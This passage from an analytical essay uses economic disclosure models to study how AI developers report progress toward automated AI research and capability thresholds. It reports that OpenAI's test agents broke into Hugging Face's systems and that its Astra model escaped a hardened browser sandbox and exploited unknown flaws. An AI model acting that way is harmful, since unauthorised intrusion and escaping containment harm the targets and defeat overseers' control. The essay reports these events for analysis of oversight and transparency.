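The two theories disagree about news just below the threshold K. In the equilibrium with the band, developers publish all of it, whereas K has no special role in Kumar and colleagues' theory. Kumar and colleagues also expect managers with long-term stakes to be less open about bad news in good times. They find that managers are less likely to disclose bad news when their private information matters little, which may be the case in high-growth industries and those with emerging technologies. AI in 2026 is a high-growth industry with emerging technologies, so the motive they describe probably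 explains little of what AI developers publish.

### Anthropic's findings from June to November 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company wrote for itself, sets thresholds for automated AI research, and the company's system cards report on them. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, dated June 30, Anthropic (2026) found the model below the threshold because it did worse than the stronger Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the model was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers and did not cross a separate threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration".

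The most specific finding is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22. The company judged that the model was at or slightly above Claude Mythos 5.1 in AI research but still far from substituting for Anthropic's staff. It also reported that its own measures showed no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" and that external tests were consistent with this. This claim is narrower than the one in July, when Anthropic stated that a model did not cross a threshold. In September it stated that its measures did not show a crossing, which would still be true if the measures were too poor to detect one.

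Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside testers, METR and Frontier Design. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, including a constrained version of a public contest in training a small language model quickly. It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR received no payment, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's text. METR said it had not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. An outside test of this kind supports a claim that capability is below a threshold much less than an audit would.

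METR had already criticised an earlier version of the argument, which appeared in the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. In a May review, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, because the survey of staff was small, its questions were too coarse, and the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the case relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, such as internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

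Later estimates moved towards the threshold. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It released the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 on October 7 (*Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, 2026), and in that model's card the estimate was 1.7 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29 and estimated 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

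| Date in 2026 | Source | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| June 30 | Sonnet 5 card | below the threshold for automated AI research |
| July 24 | Opus 5 card | below that threshold and the one for dramatic acceleration |
| September 22 | Opus 5.5 card | no sustained doubling attributable to AI; at least 1.5 times |
| October 7 | Haiku 5.5 card | about 1.7 times |
| November 5 | METR's assessment | 1.9 times, perhaps 80% of the increase due to AI |

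METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku card because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. A developer can therefore publish a figure based on its public models when including its internal models would already raise it. The firm in Wagenhofer's model has a single y that never changes, but a developer's statement that it is "below the threshold" can become outdated within weeks.

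METR's estimates leave it unclear whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone brings the pace to about 1.7 times, which is below the doubling that the September card mentions. At the top of METR's interval, 2.8, the same calculation gives about 2.4, which is above it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared the report with Anthropic's policy and thought the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. The September statement was probably a fair reading of the company's measures at the time, but those measures were too imprecise to be sure it was correct.

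The news also wasn't especially weak. Research running at one and a half times its old pace is good news for investors, and the launch post also described a customer who completed a 680,000-line code migration in less than a day. On the scale of the worked case, Anthropic in September looks more like a developer at 0.5 than one at 0.2, and a developer at 0.5 publishes even if the regulator would have ignored its silence. We therefore can't tell from Anthropic's cards whether it published to impress investors or because it feared the regulator. A developer that published a disappointing speedup, at some expense, would be much better evidence that fear of the regulator makes companies disclose.

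### Statements that a company has to make

Anthropic may have had no choice about making these statements. California's SB 53 obliges it to summarise its risk assessments at each frontier release, and it tested Opus 5.5 under the Frontier Compliance Framework that it wrote for that law, as well as under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic also reported on the threshold in the Sonnet 5 card, even though it did not consider that model its most capable, which supports this objection.

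If a developer reports on every model, we can't tell from its statements when it would choose to speak. This is a good reason not to count the cards as confirmation of Wagenhofer's model. Anthropic did write its own policy voluntarily, though, and a company that commits in advance to reporting gives up the option of staying silent later, when its news may be worse.

Routine reporting also changes what readers infer from silence. The equilibrium in which developers disclose all weak news depends on readers assuming that a silent developer is above the threshold. Readers have little reason to assume this when developers rarely report, but they would have a very good one if a company that had addressed the threshold in card after card suddenly left it out. A reporting duty can also lead readers to assume this, even if the fine for breaking it is small.

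Developers still choose some of what they disclose. The law does not require a speedup figure, yet Anthropic gave one. It also gave METR internal benchmark scores, computing records and about fifteen interviews with staff, and METR's estimate was higher than Anthropic's. A developer determined to look safe would be unlikely to do this. Anthropic may have judged that disclosure would add little regulatory burden, or even reduce it.

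Anthropic kept control of what the public saw, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the company's reason for its redactions, which was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Letting outsiders see such information is also a verification cost, even though it isn't a fee. This cost probably rises with capability, because a stronger developer's methods are worth more to its rivals. Suijs's V is the same for every type. If V is lower for weak developers, it costs them less to prove that they are below the threshold than it costs strong developers to prove anything.

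### Judgements and biased reports

The model's premise of truthful disclosure covers facts that an auditor can confirm, but Anthropic's finding that its measures showed no sustained doubling due to AI is a judgement about several uncertain quantities. Someone has to decide how long an increase must last to count as sustained, what pace to compare it with, and how much of it to credit to AI rather than to better ideas.

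Estimates of AI acceleration vary widely. METR's central estimate was about twice the old pace, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. According to Infobae, METR gave these polls very little weight because people had put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not produce an equal gain for the company. METR also cautioned that its benchmark index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check. An honest company could choose a figure on either side of the threshold from this evidence. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from METR's tests of public models that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure, so the problem may be growing.

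Beyer and Guttman drop the premise that disclosures are truthful. In their model, a manager knows the value, x, of the firm's existing assets and may sell shares to pay for a new project. The manager can publish a report that exaggerates x, but a larger exaggeration reduces the manager's own payoff by more. Investors expect the exaggeration and correct for it, so the report does not fool them. The manager still has to exaggerate, because investors would correct an honest report downwards too.

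The exaggeration is zero for the weakest firm, rises with firm value, and then falls, because a firm with very valuable assets gives up only a small share of itself to new investors and gains little by looking better. Reporting therefore costs the most for firms of intermediate value. If the cost exceeds the expected profit from the project, the manager neither reports nor invests. In the paper's example, the project needs 1 unit of capital, and an exaggeration of b costs b²/2. Every firm reports if the expected profit is 0.25, but if it is 0.12, only firms worth between roughly 0.3 and 1.3 stay silent. So a firm may publish low and high values and withhold those in between, even if nobody threatens it and lying is possible.

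Beyer and Guttman's setting fits Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, but their manager only ever overstates. A developer that also faces a regulator has a reason to understate. In the worked case without a verification cost, suppose that understating y by d costs 10d², so an understatement of 0.1 costs 0.1. If readers took reports at face value, a developer at 0.7 that claimed to be just below 0.6 would get nearly 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, compared with 0.406 for staying silent and 0.25 for telling the truth. Every developer from 0.6 to about 0.74 would rather make that claim than stay silent.

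Readers would soon notice that most developers claiming to be just below the 0.6 threshold were really above it, and the regulator would act on the claim as if it were an admission. An honest developer at 0.59 would then need an outside check to be believed. One at 0.3 would need it much less, since a developer above the threshold could not risk understating its capability by so much. Verification matters most for claims near the threshold, such as a speedup of 1.7 against a limit of 2. Ten days of testing, with the company editing the summary, is a weak check on that claim. METR's eleven weeks inside the company were a better check, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement for most of it.

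## Very strong news: disclosing despite the regulatory cost

A developer above the threshold K that publishes its capability, y, keeps y minus the regulatory cost, C. If it stays silent and the regulator leaves silent developers alone, it gets the silence price, P. It therefore publishes only if

y − C > P, or equivalently y > P + C.

A developer discloses very strong news only if investors value it at more than what they pay a silent developer plus the cost the regulator imposes. In the worked case, with K = 0.6 and C = 0.45, the news has to be above 0.856.

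"Very strong" therefore refers to a claim's effect on the developer's price, so an impressive technical result may not qualify. Suppose only half of what investors pay for a developer depends on its speedup, and the other half depends on its existing customers. An order that takes its models off the market lowers both halves, so C stays at 0.45, but a higher y now adds only half as much to the price. To justify disclosure, y would have to exceed P by 0.9 instead of 0.45, and no value on the scale is high enough. The developer most likely to publish despite a penalty is one whose value depends almost entirely on the claim that its AI will soon do its research.

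Developers are rarely certain that a regulator will act. If a developer thinks a regulator will act with probability q, its expected loss is q·C, which replaces C in the condition. The worked case has a partial equilibrium only if this expected loss is at least 0.424. In the main partial equilibrium, even a developer at the top of the scale prefers silence once the expected loss exceeds about 0.506.

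| C | Chance of action needed before any developer hides strong news | Chance above which every developer over the threshold stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 94% | never |
| 0.60 | 71% | 84% |
| 0.80 | 53% | 63% |

Every type publishes when the chance is below the value in the middle column. Developers hide news just above K but publish very strong news only if the expected loss falls within a narrow range. The range is narrow partly because the capability scale stops at 1. If capability had no upper limit, some news would always be strong enough to publish despite the loss.

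A developer that thinks a penalty is unlikely publishes strong news because investors read silence as weakness. Its disclosure fits the threshold model but would have happened without a threshold, so it does not test the model. To use an announcement as evidence, we need to know what penalty the developer could have expected at the time. We also see only the developers that disclosed. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

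### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means level AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, at which the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, the model does large portions of a task under close direction. Mint reports that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

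Anthropic did the measuring itself. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that AI systems help evaluate work done by AI. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor the measures from inside the company.

The index also measures a share of work, not a speedup. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would run about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because people still have to supervise the work it leads.

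Anthropic had little reason to expect a penalty. Five days earlier, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had called for slower progress, and President Trump had responded by rejecting new rules. The Commerce Department had shown in June that it could restrict Anthropic's models without a new law, but its concern then was a possible jailbreak. California's recommendation to cap recursive self-improvement came two months after the index.

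Anthropic's news was below the threshold under the strict definition of recursive self-improvement, which requires AI to work without people, because none of Anthropic's work had reached AL5. A regulator using a looser definition might have judged the news to be above the threshold, but no such regulator had the power to act on the figure in September. Unraveling alone therefore predicts this disclosure.

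More disclosure followed on November 5, when METR published its estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic was thus publishing strong figures while the public still lacked some of its strongest evidence, which is a reason not to treat the index as everything the company knew.

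### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI supported the claim with its own measurements. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than people worked. An agent can run all day without producing anything useful, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

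The other measurements are also hard to convert into a speedup. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing power had grown too. Success rates on researchers' tasks had generally risen, according to an AI classifier, but over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed human intervention. The definition of an intern sets no minimum success rate, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI met the goal or only came close.

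OpenAI would have found it hard to say nothing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced the September deadline in October 2025, along with a target of March 2028 for a more capable automated researcher. The public deadline removed the usual doubt about whether a developer has anything to disclose. Outsiders knew that by September the company would have a view on whether it had succeeded, and they would have taken silence as an admission that it had not.

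OpenAI was as unlikely to be penalised for the announcement as Anthropic was for its index. Public concern about OpenAI centred on its agents' behaviour. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a start-up. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, the announcement came a day after OpenAI acknowledged another incident of "misalignment". These events made government action against OpenAI more likely, but that action would have been for its security failures, which it could not undo by keeping quiet about its research.

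OpenAI used the same post to argue that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay at the same time calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. A company that feared a large C would be unlikely to make such requests alongside figures that might trigger it. This case also fits what unraveling predicts without a threshold.

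### GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's own threshold

OpenAI's announcements about its model GPT-6 Astra are only an analogy for a regulator's response to AI acceleration, because they concerned hacking ability rather than research speed and OpenAI wrote the threshold itself. But they do involve an explicit threshold K, with real consequences for a model that crosses it.

The threshold comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company first published in December 2023. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the framework identifies high-risk areas, including cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and determines which safeguards a model needs before release. The two levels that matter here are High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

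- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, a conclusion it had come to the night before. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold, the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

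OpenAI again did the measuring. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent flaws. While working on these, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protected environment and ran commands on the host computer. This evidence is stronger than a staff poll because an attack on a real system either works or fails.

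According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), crossing the threshold meant that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules, delayed parts of the release, and planned to limit the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers at first.

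*Research acceleration* measures part of this cost. In the week after August 7, the computing power that OpenAI allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to its other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop, so restricting one model left the total nearly unchanged. If a government restricted a single model, the developer could likewise shift its research computing to other models, though it would still lose the sales. C may therefore be smaller than the loss of the model suggests.

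OpenAI would have incurred this cost even if it had not published, because its framework applied once its own staff believed that Astra might be Critical, whether or not anyone outside knew. C therefore drops out of the decision to publish, as it does when a regulator already has a developer's internal records. A company's own threshold gives it no reason to hide a result from the public, but it does give the company a reason to test less thoroughly or to set the threshold high. OpenAI did the opposite in August, when it acted because it could not rule the level out.

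A government penalty was more likely in the Astra case than in the other two. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic was less than two months old when OpenAI made its August announcement, and officials who worried about a jailbreak had more reason to worry about a model that could find unknown flaws by itself. Of the three cases, only in Astra did a developer publish strong news when it could plausibly expect a substantial C.

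It is still not a clean example of y > P + C. OpenAI intended to release Astra soon, and customers and outside testers would then have discovered much of what it could do. Silence would have kept this hidden for a few weeks at most, whereas the firm in Wagenhofer's model can stay silent for good.

OpenAI also described its precautions when it disclosed the capability. It reported that in its tests Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator that weighs capability against safeguards might then leave the model alone. By limiting access, OpenAI voluntarily did some of what a regulator might have ordered.

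The August wording fits the disclosure model least. "Cannot rule out" means Astra could be on either side of the threshold. A sceptical investor would assume Astra fell short, and a sceptical regulator would assume it did not, so OpenAI risked the worse reading from both. A developer that cared only about its price and the regulator's action would have waited for a definite answer. OpenAI said it wanted to be transparent with the public and with safety and security specialists about a possible shift in capabilities.

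### Other reasons to announce strong results

A company may publish because it promised to. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had promised to tell the public more about how much AI tools were speeding up its own work. Anthropic kept that promise with its September index. OpenAI's deadline for the research intern gave it a similar reason to disclose.

This explains the timing well, but not why the company made the promise. In the worked case, a developer that doesn't yet know its own figure expects to keep 0.320 if it commits to publishing everything, and 0.435 if it keeps the choice of whether to publish and the market settles on the main partial equilibrium. It would give up that difference only if it expected C to be small or thought readers would punish silence anyway. Anthropic's promise is therefore evidence that it did not fear a penalty, but only weak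 evidence, because the company could still choose which information to release.

An incident could also explain a disclosure, since a developer may disclose what outsiders are about to discover. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face hack a week after it happened. Astra was not involved, but the hack drew attention to everything OpenAI was building.

But the risk of discovery does not by itself make disclosure the better choice. Suppose outsiders will learn a silent developer's capability with probability r. If they do, the developer gets y − C, the same as if it had published. If they don't, it gets P. Silence is still better whenever P is more than y − C, for any r below 1.

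Discovery changes the decision only if the developer loses something extra, L, when others catch it hiding. The developer then publishes if

y − C > P − r·L/(1 − r).

With an even chance of discovery and L = 0.2, the cutoff in the worked case falls from 0.856 to 0.656 at the same silence price. After the hack, OpenAI had more trust to lose from a second unwelcome surprise, so L was probably large. The risk of discovery fits the prompt August announcement about Astra better than commercial motives do, but it fits Anthropic's index poorly, because no incident was about to reveal what share of research Claude led.

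Executives say they publish to warn people. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and that this could outrun people's ability to control it. He noted that his company's warnings had brought accusations of hype and "doomerism". A developer that wants the government to act loses less when the government does, which in the model means a lower C.

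We can judge the sincerity of a company's warning by what the company gives up to act on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei paired his proposals with steps Anthropic would take on its own. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) lists pausing the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's misuse classifiers improve, and moving over 100 more technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. Amodei calls the steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic can reverse them if they prove too burdensome.

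OpenAI gave up something different in November, when its *Perplexity and Intelligence* published its models' progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, on large amounts of text. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agreed that OpenAI had published them "at a real cost to itself". Altman hoped that companies could agree on common limits. OpenAI might also benefit if regulators adopted its measure, because it knows better than anyone how its own models score.

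Anthropic's redactions to METR's report are harder to interpret, because fear of acceleration and commercial interest would both explain them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added a commercial reason to the worry about helping other developers. Any company would give the commercial reason, and one that sincerely feared acceleration would also give the other.

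Amodei also describes a recruiting benefit, separate from any effect on investors or regulators. He says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that other companies became more interested in the practice once they heard this from candidates who had turned them down. If publishing attracts researchers, a developer gains from it even when its share price doesn't move. The model leaves out recruits, but a constant benefit from publishing would work like a negative verification cost and make silence rarer at every level of capability.

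The simplest explanation is that developers want investment, a motive the unraveling argument already includes. Anthropic published its index about two months before a planned share offering that, according to KSL, could have been the largest ever. The claim that Claude leads a growing share of research is the kind that would help sell shares in an AI company. OpenAI's announcement was similarly useful to anyone deciding whether to fund its next models.

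Both companies also published less flattering figures. OpenAI reported how often people had to step in, and Anthropic reported that only about 6% of its computing power for AI research in one July week went to safety work. This is some evidence that the disclosures were not purely promotional, though a company courting investors might include such details to make its headline figure more believable.

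Anthropic's share price also suggests that investors did not expect its voluntary limits to cost the company much. On November 30, the day Amodei announced the limits, the shares rose about 8% in early trading to $98.85, according to Parekh, after dipping below their $83 offering price the week before. One morning of trading is weak evidence, and the essay announcing the limits also proposed rules that would bind Anthropic's rivals. Still, a developer whose investors react this way has little reason to hide a strong speedup from them or from the government.

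## The news withheld just above the threshold

Wagenhofer's most distinctive prediction is that news just above the threshold stays hidden. In the main partial equilibrium of the worked case, with a threshold K of 0.6 and a regulatory cost C of 0.45, a developer between 0.6 and 0.856 stays silent, and so does a developer below 0.406. Outsiders cannot tell the two apart, which protects the stronger one from the regulatory cost. To check the prediction, outsiders have to look for missing results.

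The largest developers cannot be completely silent. California's SB 53 requires them to summarise risk assessments, and Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). A developer in the withheld band would have to withhold news from documents it publishes anyway. It could redact a figure, replace it with a broad category, change the threshold, or never take the measurement. Developers also do these things for ordinary reasons, so finding one does not establish a motive.

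### Redactions and broad categories

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026, covering the period to July 15. METR later compared the public and private versions and judged that the public one understated how much research was accelerating. The understatement is in the direction the prediction requires, since a reader of the public version would place Anthropic lower on the scale. But METR's estimate for the autumn was slightly below a doubling, so Anthropic may have been below the threshold, where a developer has no reason to hide evidence from a regulator.

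Anthropic's policy allows redactions for reasons including legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. In its report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had removed text that would help people misuse the model, or that would reveal commercial information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". The company gave the full text to an internal team that tests the arguments in such reports. METR read a version that included five passages missing from the public one.

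A redaction reveals more than silence does, because readers can see that the company is withholding something. Developers should redact more as capability rises whether they are worried about rivals or regulators. Worry about rivals should grow fairly smoothly, though, while the regulatory cost begins at the threshold K. A sudden increase in redactions when a developer passed a known threshold would therefore suggest that it was worried about regulators.

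Outside reviewers could look for such an increase. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic (2025) asked METR to comment on whether its redactions were appropriate, and version 3.0 of the policy asks reviewers to judge the scope of redactions and whether they affect the conclusions. The policy requires a review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and its executives, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, decide whether the redactions are significant.

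Broad categories hide news less visibly. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with less conviction, because models now score too close to the maximum on its best task-based tests for the tests to separate them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company also saw signs that models were getting better at automated research.

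A category can hide that a developer has crossed the regulator's threshold only if it covers capabilities on both sides of that threshold. Suppose every developer must publish either its exact capability or the word "low", and "low" is true of anything up to 0.8. If we solve for the price as before, developers below 0.366 and those from 0.6 to 0.8 choose "low". Investors pay them 0.366, and the regulator does nothing. If "low" ended at 0.6, no developer above the threshold could truthfully use it, and the withheld band would disappear. Anthropic's rating describes the risk that remains after safeguards, so no particular level of capability forces the rating to change.

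Other parts of the August report do not look like concealment. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company disclosed an internal model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. A developer trying to look weaker than it was could have left that model out.

### Changing the threshold

Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated AI research in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet. The table compares it with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

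| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AI that can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher; a higher one for "dramatic acceleration" | AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams |
| Working test | a model that cannot yet do a wide range of 2–8 hour software tasks is below both | a model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
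| If the evidence is unclear | Anthropic acts as though the model has crossed | the threshold applies once Anthropic determines that the model meets the test |
| Consequences | stronger security and a written case that misaligned goals are under control | planned work on security, monitoring and alignment, and outside review of Risk Reports |
| Halting development | no training or deployment without adequate safeguards | delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if its competitors have strong safety measures |

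The timing looks suspicious. On February 10, two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the old thresholds. It added that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Under the old policy, failing to rule out a crossing would have counted as crossing the threshold.

When it released the new version, Anthropic (2026) explained that fixed capability levels had been more ambiguous than it expected, and that it could not tell whether models approaching them had passed them. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to implement the safeguards for the highest levels alone. Anthropic had considered defining those safeguards so that it could comply easily, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. The policy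 adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

The new version also created the Risk Reports, so it committed Anthropic to publishing more and doing less, as the disclosure model would lead us to expect. Suppose K in the worked case rises from 0.6 to 0.7 while C stays at 0.45. C is then too small to support a partial equilibrium, and every type publishes. A developer at 0.65, which used to hide its figure, now publishes it and loses nothing. A company that can raise the threshold has less need to conceal its results, but outsiders who learn the figure no longer get the response that the old threshold would have triggered.

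This holds only for thresholds that regulators enforce. Anthropic bears the burdens of its own policy whether or not it publishes, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. The change therefore matters for disclosure mainly if a government later adopts Anthropic's definition.

In April Anthropic clarified that doubling the rate of progress, the new threshold, means doubling the overall pace at which AI capabilities improve, not the productivity of researchers. Anthropic considered this a minor edit that did not significantly change the policy. But the same company can meet the threshold under one reading and not the other. In Anthropic's March poll, the median employee reported about four times the output, which is well above a doubling of productivity even if the true gain was somewhat lower. Under the reading Anthropic confirmed, its published estimates for the autumn, at least 1.5 and then 1.7 times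 the old pace, were still below the threshold.

### Not measuring

A developer may also have no figure to withhold. Dye (1985) models this possibility, and *With a Grain of Salt* (Libgober, Michaeli and Wiedman, 2023) restates the model. A manager knows the firm's value with probability p and otherwise knows nothing. An informed manager can publish the value truthfully or stay silent, while an uninformed one can only stay silent and cannot prove their lack of information. Investors who hear nothing therefore average over uninformed firms, which are typical in value, and informed firms with bad news. Informed managers publish only values above a cutoff, which is below the average firm value and falls as p rises.

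If values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the cutoff t is also the price of silence. Investors underpay uninformed firms, worth 0.5 on average, and overpay informed silent ones, and the two errors have to balance:

(1 − p)(0.5 − t) = p·t²/2

With p = 0.9, t is 0.240. Adding the regulator from the worked case further raises the market price of a developer that stays silent and widens the range of news it withholds.

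| Chance that the developer has a figure | Price of silence, no regulator | Price of silence, with regulator | Withheld from the threshold up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.406 | 0.600 to 0.856 |
| 90% | 0.240 | 0.436 | 0.600 to 0.886 |
| 50% | 0.414 | 0.479 | 0.600 to 0.929 |

Dye's doubt about whether the developer has a figure also helps settle which equilibrium results. When everyone knows that it has one, the worked case has three equilibria, and full disclosure is one of them because readers can assume the worst of a silent developer. That inference fails if the developer may not have measured its speedup, and once the chance of that exceeds about 3%, the only equilibrium left is the one with the wide withheld band. Outsiders are rarely 97% sure that a developer has measured its speedup, so this is a fairly strong reason to expect partial disclosure wherever C is large enough.

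A developer might also choose not to measure its acceleration. Jin and colleagues cite Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) for the idea that sellers may decline to collect data on quality so that nobody can later demand it. In the worked case, a developer that everyone knows to be uninformed gets 0.5, because readers estimate it at the average and the regulator does not act. A developer that measures expects 0.435 if it may choose what to publish and 0.320 if it has to publish everything. In both cases, the shortfall from 0.5 is the regulatory cost multiplied by the chance of incurring it. Without a regulator, a developer would expect 0.5 either way.

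A rule triggered by a certain evaluation result therefore discourages the evaluation. The developer will still measure if the figure is useful enough to its managers in dividing staff and computing power, but it may avoid the form of measurement that the rule describes. Not measuring protects a developer only while readers think that a typical developer is below K. If the average were 0.65, the regulator would act against a developer that had measured nothing.

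Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy removed this temptation, at least on paper, by treating an unclear result as crossing the threshold. Version 3.0 relies on a promise to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. Saturated tests and crude surveys can also leave a developer ignorant unintentionally. METR's review of the February Risk Report found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as negative. But Anthropic also polled its research staff in March, introduced its index in September and gave METR internal data, which a developer trying to avoid knowing would not do.

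### How people interpret silence

The model assumes that readers value a silent developer correctly on average. A laboratory study by Jin and colleagues casts doubt on this. In the study, a sender could report or withhold a number, and a receiver had to guess it. The number was a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and the main sessions had 324 participants and 7,290 pairings. Theory predicts that senders report every number except perhaps 1.

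| Number drawn | Share of senders who reported it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 2 | 44.5% |
| 3 | more than 80% |
| 4 or 5 | more than 90% |

In the sessions without feedback, senders earned more by hiding a 2 than by reporting it, because receivers who saw no report guessed about 2.2 or 2.3 on average. Receivers knew that senders hid the 1s, but they underestimated how many senders reported a 2 or a 3, and so they overestimated the hidden numbers. When the experimenters raised the stakes tenfold, receivers lost about the same share of their possible earnings.

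With immediate feedback, participants learned the true number after every round, and by the last 15 rounds they had almost stopped guessing too high. The 2018 revision of the paper gives less reason than the 2015 version to think general information helps, since a table of how often senders had reported each number made no significant difference. Investors and officials get little immediate feedback because they seldom find out what a silent developer knew.

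A follow-up with numbers from 1 to 10 gives a rough idea of how this affects the withheld band. Hidden numbers averaged 2.6 and receivers guessed 3.4, an error of about 0.09 of the whole scale. If readers in the worked case overvalue silent developers by that much, the value they assign to a silent developer rises from 0.406 to 0.588, and every developer above the threshold stays silent. With half that error, the withheld band extends to about 0.98.

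The same overestimate of a silent developer that impresses investors makes a regulator more suspicious. If readers overvalued silence by 0.1, the regulator would estimate 0.6 and act against every silent developer. These figures show only how sensitive the band is to readers' errors, because the experiment had no regulator, most of its participants were undergraduates, and officials may make quite different mistakes.

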